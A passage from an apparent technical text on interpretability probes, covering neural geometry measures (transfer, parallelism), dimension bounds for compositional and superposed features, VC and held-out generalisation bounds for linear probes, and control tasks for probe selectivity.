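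| Separable groupings | 7 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Highest possible average accuracy over all groupings | 0.89 | 1 |
| Transfer for truth | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parallelism score for truth | 1 | 0 |

Transfer can also be worse than chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a classifier trained on neural activity to tell whether a participant's own position was on the left or right of a screen. When tested on the position of prey, its accuracy was 0.73 for the prey the participant had chosen but 0.32 for the prey the participant had not chosen. A score that far below 0.5 means that the neurons encoded the unchosen prey's position, but with left and right reversed.

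With scattered points, the truth probe reaches 100% held-out accuracy, but so do probes for the 34 other groupings, most of which mean nothing. The truth probe's score is good evidence that the network distinguishes the eight conditions, but very weak evidence that it represents truth. To notice this, a researcher has to compare the truth probe with probes for other groupings, not only with chance. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found the same pattern in simulated neurons with random responses to colour, shape and the combination of the two. A linear classifier could decode all three variables, but transfer was at chance for each.

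Good transfer is stronger evidence, but only about the variables the researcher varied. If the true sentences were longer than the false ones in every condition, a probe that detected length would transfer perfectly, so ruling out such correlates requires other tests.

### Context in a reversal-learning task

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied these measures to 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On each trial, the model read one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answered "left" or "right". A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct answers for all four words. A model that has inferred that there are two contexts can reverse its answers for the other three words after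 one mistake, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four.

Each model completed 30 sessions. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first different word after a switch became apparent. They then compared the activations in sessions with and without inference. They sampled 15 correct trials from each of the eight conditions, which were the combinations of context, answer and reward.

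They used two null comparisons. For decoding, they shuffled the labels of individual trials. This is a weak test, since all 35 groupings could pass it if the activations merely distinguished the eight conditions. For transfer and parallelism, they shuffled the entries of the activations, using a different order for each condition. This can leave the conditions distinct but destroys any direction they share. They counted an increase as significant only if the value with inference was above the 95th percentile of the null results and the difference between the two kinds of session passed a permutation test corrected for the 35 groupings.

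The table gives the averages for context, with sessions without inference first and sessions with inference second.

| Activations and conditions | Decoding | Transfer | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new word, by context, answer and reward | 0.895 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.911 | 0.598 → 0.702 |
| After the new word, by context, answer and reward | 0.728 → 0.861 | 0.576 → 0.666 | 0.468 → 0.549 |
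| After the new word, by context and word | 0.788 → 0.862 | 0.754 → 0.850 | 0.407 → 0.495 |

After the model read the new word, its answer and the reward were also easier to decode in sessions with inference. But the directions for the answer were less parallel, and the reward had lower transfer and parallelism. Of the variables Zeng and Wang singled out, only context rose in decoding, transfer and parallelism. Decoding results alone would not have shown this difference.

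A transfer score also depends on which conditions the researcher holds out. After the new word, with inference, the score was 0.666 when the classifier was tested on new combinations of context, answer and reward, but 0.850 when it was trained to identify context with two of the words and tested with the other two.

Before the new word, context was easy to decode and transferred well even in sessions without inference. The prompt gave plenty of evidence about the current context, because it contained all earlier trials with their correct answers and most trials came well after a switch. The models could evidently represent the context in a form that generalised and still fail to use it when the answers switched.

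Zeng and Wang also tried to change the geometry. Fine-tuning the models on other sequences from the same task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. Averaged over these sessions, transfer for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the differences between conditions more parallel, not to predict text, and the share rose to 43.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry matters. However, the training used the true context, answer and reward of each trial to decide which activations to compare, so it also gave the models information about the task.

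### A rule that did not transfer

Fascianelli and colleagues found a similar gap between decoding and transfer in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and then looked at one of two targets. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant it should choose the same target as on the previous trial, and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant it should switch. Both monkeys performed the task with the same high accuracy. The researchers analysed 205 neurons from the first monkey's prefrontal cortex and 188 from the second's.

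While the picture was on the screen, a linear classifier could decode the rule, "stay" or "switch", from both monkeys' neurons. In the first monkey, though, the picture's shape transferred best, and transfer for the rule was at chance. In the second monkey, the rule transferred best and shape was at chance. The first monkey's neurons may have represented the individual pictures, which is enough to decode the rule. But a classifier trained to decode the rule from rectangles only has to tell vertical from horizontal, which does not help it with yellow and purple squares. After the picture disappeared, the rule began to transfer in the first monkey too.

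The difference in geometry led the team to look at the monkeys' behaviour again, and they found a matching difference in reaction times that they had missed. With only two monkeys, this is suggestive at best. But from the decoding results alone, both animals would have seemed to represent the rule in the same way.

The example also includes a grouping that a classifier couldn't decode if the neural activity formed a simple cube with the previous target, the rule and the shape as its axes. The correct target depends on the previous target and the rule together, just as the diagonal that a square's corner lies on depends on both of the corner's coordinates. A classifier could decode the chosen target in both monkeys, so their neural activity can't have formed such a cube.

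More decodable groupings do not necessarily mean that an animal knows more. Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward. The average decoding accuracy over 35 groupings fell as the animals learned. Colour, shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant to the reward, became harder to decode, while accuracy for the combination that predicted the reward did not change significantly.

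### The dimensions that all combinations need

The cube holds three variables in three dimensions, which is the fewest possible. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that linear probes can read k concepts correctly in every combination only if the activations have at least k dimensions.

There are 2^k possible combinations of k yes-or-no concepts. Each concept's probe has its own hyperplane. Two activations with different combinations must lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane, so the k hyperplanes must cut the space into at least 2^k regions.

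In a plane, one line makes two regions and a second line can make four. A third line crosses the first two in at most two places, so it passes through at most three regions and splits each in two. This makes seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. In d dimensions, k hyperplanes make at most

Σ_{r=0..d} C(k, r)

regions, which is less than 2^k whenever d < k. This is the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah bound, although the roles have changed. There, the points were fixed and the hyperplane could move, while here the hyperplanes are fixed and the activations can be anywhere.

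Concepts with more than two values, such as colours, need no extra dimensions in principle. The lower bound of k dimensions for k concepts still applies, because the probes must be able to separate any two values of each concept. k dimensions are also enough if each coordinate stores the value of one concept as a number, so 4,096 dimensions could hold 4,096 independent concepts in every combination. In experiments on synthetic data, Uselis and colleagues found that training with ordinary cross-entropy came close to this limit, while binary cross-entropy typically needed about twice as many dimensions.

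They also asked what geometry activations must have for probes to transfer to new combinations of concepts. Suppose gradient descent fits logistic-regression probes for k yes-or-no concepts using only k + 1 combinations: a starting combination and k others that each change one concept. Suppose also that the probes classify all 2^k combinations correctly and assign them the same probabilities whichever starting combination is used. Then the activations must be sums of one part per concept, and the directions in which the concepts change must be perpendicular. The activations again form a cube, except that its sides can have different lengths.

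Real networks fit this description only partly. In image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, such sums explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the directions the probes used, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with a better fit also tended to be more accurate on combinations missing from the probes' training data.

### Storing features and reading them back

Most concepts are absent from any particular text. If only a few can be present at once, a layer can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many more. They call the concepts features. Feature i has a value zᵢ between −1 and 1, which is zero when the feature is absent. There are m features, and at most s are nonzero for any one input.

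Researchers often say that a network stores features linearly, but Garg, Kleinberg and Peng point out that this could mean two things. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of one fixed vector per feature:

x = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m.

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x differs from zᵢ by less than some tolerance ε. A network can have linear representation without linear accessibility. The score bᵢ·x is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all features j, so any active feature can interfere with reading the others.

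A probe vector can point in a different direction from the vector it reads. Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the "cat" vector is 1 and its dot product with the "happy" vector is 0. The probe (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly. But the "cat" probe is at 45 degrees to the "cat" vector. Garg and colleagues construct more extreme cases, in which every probe is almost perpendicular to the vector it reads and all the feature vectors point in nearly the same direction. Such cases can't occur if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small. Without such a restriction, we can't infer the direction in which the network represents a concept from the weights of an accurate probe.

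For a fixed tolerance ε, about s²·log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read all m features when at most s are active at once. In the proof, each feature has a random vector with entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and this vector also serves as the feature's probe. With enough dimensions, the dot product of any two different vectors is probably smaller than ε/s in absolute value, so the total interference from the active features is less than ε.

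Suppose d = 4,096 and ε = 1/2, which is accurate enough to tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present. The proof then guarantees room for about 8.9 million features if at most 4 are active at once, but only about 28,000 if at most 5 are. If at most 6 are active, the guarantee drops to about 1,200 features, fewer than the 4,096 that perpendicular directions would allow.

Linear probes need at least about (s²/log s)·log(m/s) dimensions, so no choice of vectors can do much better than s²·log m. The products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m table with values close to 1 on the diagonal. If d is too small, the table's rank is too low for all the other values to be close to zero. Some probe must then have at least 2s features that each interfere with it by more than ε/s. At least s of these push the score in the same direction, so an input that activates s of those produces an error larger than ε. Garg, Kleinberg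 and Peng show that adding an offset and a nonlinear activation function to the probe does not help much.

Nonlinear methods need only about s·log(m/s) dimensions to recover the features exactly, a result from 2006 work on compressed sensing. An activation can therefore be a linear sum that includes a feature no linear probe can read reliably.

The bounds contain s² because the probes must work for every possible set of active features, including sets whose interference all adds up. For most sets, positive and negative interference partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that about s·log m dimensions are enough if the directions are random and the probes only need to work with high probability for a given set. With 4,096 dimensions, 8.9 million features and the same tolerance, this bound allows 24 active features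 instead of 4, with at most a 1% chance that any feature's reading is off by more than the tolerance.

Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so the directions in real networks are not random. This overlap makes the features easier to read in familiar texts, because each raises the other's score, but it makes unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July" harder to read.

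## What VC dimension guarantees about new examples

Some linear probe may be able to detect a concept in a layer's activations, but a researcher still has to find that probe using a limited number of labelled examples. VC theory addresses how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on the ones used to train it.

A probe's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the distribution that produced the training examples. Its training error is the share of the n training examples that it mislabels. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the two that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Below, δ is 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

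### From one probe to a whole family

Suppose the researcher fixes a probe before seeing any of the n examples. Each example is then like a toss of the same biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed share of errors differs from the true error rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

The inequality does not hold for a probe that training chose because it did well on those same examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, goes through the standard repair. If the family contains K probes, the chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than t is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives

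t = √((ln K + ln(2/δ))/(2n)).

This limit holds for every probe in the family, so it holds for whichever one training picks. It depends on the logarithm of K, so it grows slowly as the family gets larger. Going from a thousand probes to a million raises ln K from 6.9 to 13.8.

There are infinitely many linear probes, so this formula is useless for them as it stands. But on a finite set of examples, two probes that produce the same labelling make the same mistakes, and the number of labellings is finite. The difficulty is that true error depends on all possible examples and not just on a finite set. The proof gets round this with an imaginary second sample, called a ghost sample. Younes gives the steps:

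1. Draw a second sample of n examples. If some probe's true error exceeds its training error by more than t, then with probability at least one half, its error on the second sample exceeds its training error by at least t/2. (This needs nt² ≥ 2.)
2. Pair each training example with one from the second sample, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. All 2n examples come from the same source, so swapping does not change the probabilities. For any one labelling of the 2n examples, the swaps produce a difference of t/2 or more with probability at most e^(−nt²/8).
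3. The family can label the 2n examples in at most S(2n) ways, where S is the shattering coefficient. The chance that any of these labellings produces such a difference is therefore at most S(2n)·e^(−nt²/8).

We double this because of the "one half" in the first step, and double it again to cover gaps in both directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe in the family then has a gap of at most

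√((8/n)(ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ))).

The shattering coefficient has taken the place of K. For a family with VC dimension h, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits ln S(2n) to h·ln(2en/h), which gives the textbook form:

√((8/n)(h·ln(2en/h) + ln(4/δ))).

The first term in the inner bracket accounts for choosing among many labellings. The second accounts for the confidence level and is small, rising only from 4.4 to 15.2 when confidence goes from 95% to 99.9999%. The factor 8/n shrinks as the sample grows. It is 16 times the 1/(2n) in the formula for K probes because the ghost-sample argument is less precise.

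If a family could shatter sets of every size, ln S(2n) would be 2n·ln 2. The n would then cancel in the bound, which would stay above 3.3 no matter how many examples the researcher collected. With a finite VC dimension, ln S(2n) grows only about as fast as ln n, so the bound approaches zero as n increases.

### Thirty-five million examples

An affine probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has VC dimension h = 4,097. With 65,536 training examples, or 16 per dimension, the term h·ln(2en/h) is about 18,295 and the bound is about 1.495. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Using Cover's exact count of labellings lowers it only to 1.492.

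The bound falls below 1 at about 180,000 examples and below 0.5, the error rate of guessing, at about 934,000. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 35 million examples. For the 100 sentences of the running example, a probe may be able to shatter the training sentences and the ghost sample together, and the bound is 3.4.

The table shows that smaller families need fewer examples. Its figures apply when the researcher fixes the direction, or the 16 or 64 dimensions, without looking at the sample.

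| Probe family | VC dimension | Bound with 65,536 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction with a threshold | 1 | 0.05 | 12,400 |
| 16 fixed coordinates | 17 | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| 64 fixed dimensions | 65 | 0.26 | 563,000 |
| 16 coordinates chosen in training | at most 302 | at most 0.51 | at most 2.6 million |
| Full affine probe | 4,097 | 1.49 | 35 million |

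Any guarantee that covers every distribution has to require some of this data. Suppose new examples come, with equal probability, from 4,097 points that the probe can shatter, and a coin toss has fixed each point's label. Some probe labels every point correctly, but the labels of the points already seen give no information about the others. After 1,000 draws, about 78% of the points are still unseen, so any learning method will mislabel about 39% of new examples on average. Reducing this to 10% takes about 6,600 draws, so no such guarantee could promise an average error of 10% with fewer.

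The 35 million figure is thousands of times higher, partly because the VC bound also covers noisy labels and every probe in the family, even those no sensible training method would choose.

### A miscounted family

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report a much more encouraging figure. To estimate how many examples researchers need to compare two probes, they start from a bound for finite families. The number of probes is finite because a computer typically stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Their formula, √(2·ln(2K/δ)/n) with δ = 10⁻⁸, limits how much less accurate the trained probe can be than the best probe in the family. For 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 examples, they get a bound of 0.039, and they calculate that 40,000 examples are enough for a bound of 0.05.

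These numbers depend on a mistake in counting the probes. Each of a probe's d + 1 parameters can take any of 2^32 values independently of the others, so the counts multiply and the number of probes, K, is 2^(32(d + 1)). Zhu and colleagues instead take K to be 2^32 × (d + 1). For d = 4,096, the correct count is 2^131,104, and theirs is about 2^44.

A family of 2^44 probes can shatter at most 44 points. But the probes in the earlier construction shatter 4,097 points, the origin and d others, using only the values ±0.5 and ±1.5, which a 32-bit number can store exactly. So there must be at least 2^4,097 probes. With the correct count, the bound of 0.039 becomes about 1.67, and a bound of 0.05 requires about 73 million examples.

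The mistake carries over to the dataset sizes that the paper recommends. Zhu and colleagues first run a small pilot to find the difference in accuracy between two probes, then ask for enough examples to bring the bound down to half that difference. In one case, they compared the language model BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The task was to detect whether someone had swapped two words in a sentence. The pilot found a difference of 13.1 percentage points, for which they recommend 22,263 training examples. The correct count would give about 7.9 million, far more than the 240,000 available for the task.

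Zhu and colleagues' experiments on statistical power do not use the bound, so those results still hold. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually want it to be at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew test examples and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong.

With the damaged BERT, 256 test examples and 1,024 training examples were enough for a reliable comparison. BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, performed more similarly at telling past-tense from present-tense verbs. Comparing them took more than 1,024 test examples, and 4,096 were enough. On the swapped-word task, even about 16,400 test examples were too few to reliably distinguish logistic regression from a small multilayer probe.

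The recommended sizes always had enough power, and Zhu and colleagues took this as support for their method. But this check could not have exposed the mistake, because if 1,024 training examples are enough, so are 22,263 and 7.9 million. Their simulations are the better guide to dataset size because they measure how often two particular probes disagree, instead of allowing for the worst probe in the family.

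### Why probes do better than the bound

In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can usually fit any labels on 200 points. So for 100 training sentences and 100 new ones, some hyperplane normally gets every training sentence right and every new one wrong. The VC bound must hold even for this hyperplane, though there is no reason to expect a training method that never uses the new sentences to find it.

#### Margins

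One way to get a better bound is to count only labellings that a probe can produce with a wide margin. Consider probes without an offset whose weight vector w has length 1, and suppose that no activation is longer than R. Take n activations that these probes can shatter with a margin of at least γ for every labelling. For any labels yᵢ, some w then satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these up gives

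nγ ≤ w·Σ yᵢxᵢ ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖.

If each label is chosen by a fair coin toss, the cross terms yᵢyⱼxᵢ·xⱼ (i ≠ j) in ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² average to zero. The average of ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² is therefore Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR², so at least one labelling gives a sum no longer than R√n. For that labelling, nγ ≤ R√n, so n ≤ (R/γ)².

This bound does not depend on the dimension d. If the margin is a tenth of R, probes can shatter at most 100 points with that margin, whether the activations have 4,096 entries or a million. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the bound is smaller than the VC dimension unless the margin is below about R/64.

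The calculation also shows that the root mean square margin for random labels is at most R/√n, counting a labelling that no probe can separate as having a margin of zero. For 1,000 sentences this bound is about R/32, so a margin of R/10 would suggest that the labels match some structure in the activations. For 100 sentences the bound is R/10, and random labels reach it if the activations are perpendicular and equally long, so a margin of R/10 may not be evidence of such structure.

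Margin-based error bounds replace h with a quantity close to (R/γ)². *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) gave the first such bound that is tight, up to constant factors, when every training example has the required margin. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) extended this to cases where only some examples do. These results establish how the error depends on the margin and the sample size, but not the constants, which matter a great deal for a dataset of a few hundred sentences.

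Margins also depend on the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying an uninformative coordinate by 1,000 can greatly increase R without widening the margin, which makes the bound worse even though the same labellings remain separable. Standardising the activations before training therefore changes the margin bound.

#### Effective dimension

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) cites analyses of text and image embeddings in which a few principal components explain most of the variance. If activations lay exactly in a 64-dimensional subspace, a probe on them would have the same capacity as a probe in 64 dimensions.

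Younes gives a bound that can take advantage of this. It uses the number of labellings that the family can produce on the actual training set, in place of the maximum over all sets of that size:

√(6·ln S(x₁, …, xₙ)/n) + 4√(ln(2/δ)/n).

This is about 1.21 for 65,536 activations in general position in 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.25 if they are in general position within a 64-dimensional subspace.

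But low effective dimension helps only if something discourages large weights, such as a penalty on the length of w, or removes the minor directions, such as compression to the leading components. Otherwise, even a tiny amount of variation in the other 4,032 directions can leave the activations in general position in all 4,096 dimensions. A probe can then use large weights to exploit that variation, and the number of separable labellings does not fall.

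Other bounds use intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the activations lie, even if that surface is curved. The bound in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of examples and k is the intrinsic dimension. For k = 10, this factor is 0.33 at 65,536 examples and reaches 0.1 only at ten billion. The bound may help explain why some representations generalise better than others, but it shrinks too slowly to be a practical way to certify a probe.

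#### What training chooses

Training methods favour some separating hyperplanes over others. When gradient descent fits a logistic-regression probe starting from w = 0, each step adds multiples of the training activations to w, so w stays in the span of those activations. If the labels are separable and there is no penalty on the weights, the direction of w approaches that of the hyperplane with the widest margin. Zhao describes this as implicit regularisation, because the method favours wide margins even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require them.

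Whether a good hyperplane exists depends on how the network arranges its activations, so the VC bound cannot guarantee it. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, prove that one exists for image networks trained in a particular way. The training pulls together the representations of altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions, and pushes those of other images apart. The result assumes that chains of similar images connect the members of each cluster, such as a breed of dog, and that very few connect images from different classes. If the representation also has more dimensions than there are clusters, some linear probe will have a small error. The number of labelled examples needed to find it grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

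The guarantee applies to any classes made up of whole clusters, whether they are dogs and cats or an arbitrary grouping that puts bulldogs with Siamese cats. Good generalisation therefore does not distinguish meaningful groupings from arbitrary ones. Linear decodability did not either for the scattered points, because a linear classifier could decode all 35 groupings.

### Real labels and random labels

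The VC bound depends only on h, n and δ, so it is the same whether the labels mark a concept that the network represents or are made up, although probes behave very differently in the two cases.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) studied nine models that answer questions about images. They gave each model 1,000 questions, once with the correct image and once with a black one, and trained probes to tell from the activations which image the model had received. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an accuracy of at least 0.99 on held-out examples.

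Hong and Quan also ran a control on three of the models, because high-dimensional activations might have made any two groups easy to separate. They randomly split the 1,000 activations from the proper images into two classes of 500 and fitted the same kind of probe. It standardised the activations, reduced them to 128 principal components and applied logistic regression. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest and repeats until every example has been tested.

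| Model | Layers | Average accuracy with random labels | Best layer with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 0.485 | 0.530 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 | 0.478 | 0.513 |

The averages are slightly below 0.5, but by no more than one would expect from a single random assignment of 1,000 labels.

Each probe in the control had 800 training examples and a VC dimension of 129, which makes the VC bound about 2.1. For the real task, with 1,600 training examples, the bound is about 1.7. Both bounds are useless because the gap between training and held-out accuracy can't exceed 1 anyway. A least-squares probe with 128 inputs and an offset would correctly classify about 67% of 800 random labels in training, but would do no better than chance on held-out examples. With the real labels, training accuracy can be only slightly higher than held-out accuracy,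 which is already close to 1.

The control shows that accidental fits do not explain the score of 0.99, but it provides much less evidence about what the probe detects. Hong and Quan conclude only that the models register the missing image, not that the models use this signal when answering. A stricter control gives the random labels a consistent pattern that a probe can memorise and reuse on held-out examples.

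### What a held-out set shows

A researcher with held-out examples can mostly ignore the VC dimension. As Younes points out, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a trained probe if the test examples are independent of the training examples. With m test examples, the true accuracy is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the measured accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.043. The margin doesn't depend on d or h, so it is the same for a probe with one weight as for a network with a billion.

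Testing a probe on 185 held-out examples is enough for a margin of error of ±0.1. The VC bound guarantees the same margin for the full affine probe only with 35 million training examples.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when a probe makes few mistakes. A probe with a true error of ε classifies all m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 test examples, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true error is below 0.3%.

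Tokens from the same sentence are not independent examples. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe may score well by recognising the sentence. The same can happen with pairs of passages that share their wording, like those that Abdelwahab and colleagues used to detect ambition. Keeping each sentence or pair on one side of the split prevents this, and the sample size in the formula is then the number of sentences or pairs.

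Picking the best of many probes also weakens the result, as in the earlier example with 32 layers. If 40 independent probes guess at random, the best one averages about 61% accuracy on 100 test examples, but only about 53% on 1,000.

The effect appears even though layers are not independent. In Hong and Quan's control, which used random labels, the best layer beat the average by 3 to 4.5 percentage points.

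When a researcher searches among K probes, the formula for a finite family replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ), which widens the margin of error so that it holds for all K probes at once.

| Probes tried on the test set | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples | 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.136 | ±0.043 | ±0.014 |
| 40 | ±0.192 | ±0.061 | ±0.019 |
| 1,000 | ±0.230 | ±0.073 | ±0.023 |

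Trying 1,000 probes weakens the guarantee less than cutting the test set from 1,000 examples to 100. The count, K, must include everything the researcher compared on the test set, including layers, penalties, token positions and ways of cleaning the data. It is simpler to make all these choices on a separate validation set and use the test set once, which brings K back to 1.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to image networks. It uses a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than a linear probe, giving each image the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's representation. The guarantee accounts for choosing k from seven values. Using the representation from DINOv2-L/14, a 304-million-parameter image model from Meta, the classifier mislabelled 0.9% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in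 ten classes. The guaranteed upper limit on the error rate was 1.4%.

Another comparison used two copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, one pretrained and one with random weights. The pretrained copy had a measured error of 18.0% and a guaranteed limit of 20.1%, while the random copy had a measured error of 63.3% and a limit of 65.8%. Both copies have 11.7 million parameters, so a bound based on the number of parameters would be the same for both. The held-out guarantee adds only about two percentage points to each measured error, and nearly all the difference between the two limits comes from what the pretrained network learned.

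### New examples from somewhere else

In the VC bound, the margin bounds and the held-out intervals, true error means error on the distribution that produced the sample. If new examples come from a different distribution, the guarantees do not apply.

Suppose a held-out test establishes that a probe's error is at most 2%, but the company using it later finds that 30% of its traffic is of a kind missing from the test set. The guarantee does not limit the error on that 30%, so the overall error could be as high as 31.4%. In practice, probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

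Göring and colleagues built and tested their classifier with labelled images from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to test classifiers trained on the original ImageNet. Their certificate gives useful limits on ImageNet-V2, and they say this shows that it extends to distribution shift. The guarantee is valid for this second distribution, but it required labelled examples from that distribution. A certificate from the original ImageNet would not have covered the new photographs.

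A random split into training and test sets gives both sets the same correlates, so the earlier probe that responds only to negation would have a valid guarantee of about 95% accuracy.

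## Control tasks, selectivity and the dispute over simple probes

A probe tested on new sentences can still rely on memorisation. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs. Most words in the test sentences also appeared in the training sentences. If the activations reveal which word the network is processing, the probe can learn a label for each word and reuse it, without finding anything that nouns have in common.

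### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that represent each word in the context of its sentence, using 1,024 numbers per layer. The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". The text came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations. They built the control task as follows:

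1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in both the training and the held-out sentences, whatever the word is doing in the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on these tags and measure its accuracy on the held-out sentences.

A control task might tag "run" as an adjective everywhere and "of" as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, but a probe that can identify the word "run" can tag it correctly in a new sentence if "run" was in the training data. The highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus a small amount from chance on the rest.

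Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. Their linear probe computes a linear score for each tag and picks the highest-scoring tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
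| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the two kinds of probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the probe with a hidden layer is far better at learning arbitrary ones. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since its 71.2% accuracy on the arbitrary tags is well above chance.

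Control accuracy shows how well the probe can do by recognising words, but the same probe may have relied on something else on the real task. Subtracting control accuracy from real-task accuracy therefore does not separate a memorised part from a genuine part.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make probes more selective. Limiting the rank to 10 forces all 45 scores to depend on the same 10 directions in the activations. Limiting the rank this way or shrinking the hidden layer barely affected accuracy on the real tags. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the 39,832 sentences also increased selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate tag for each word. A suitable amount of weight decay, which penalises large weights, increased selectivity too. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero during training, was the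 most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did little to make probes with hidden layers more selective.

In a harder task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word or the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. Weight decay raised its selectivity to 6.2 points but lowered its accuracy on the real task to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the bilinear probe could not extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe.

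### Two layers in reverse order

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%). But its control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The probe with a hidden layer showed the same reversal.

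Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to ELMo's input. Knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech, so the first layer's small advantage may come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar. They offer this as an alternative hypothesis, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the numbers alone.

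### One labelling instead of all of them

The shattering coefficient is the largest number of labellings that a probe family can produce on any set of a given number of points. In a control task, researchers randomly assign each word a label, which it keeps everywhere it appears, and measure how well a probe trained with a particular method learns this one labelling from a network's activations.

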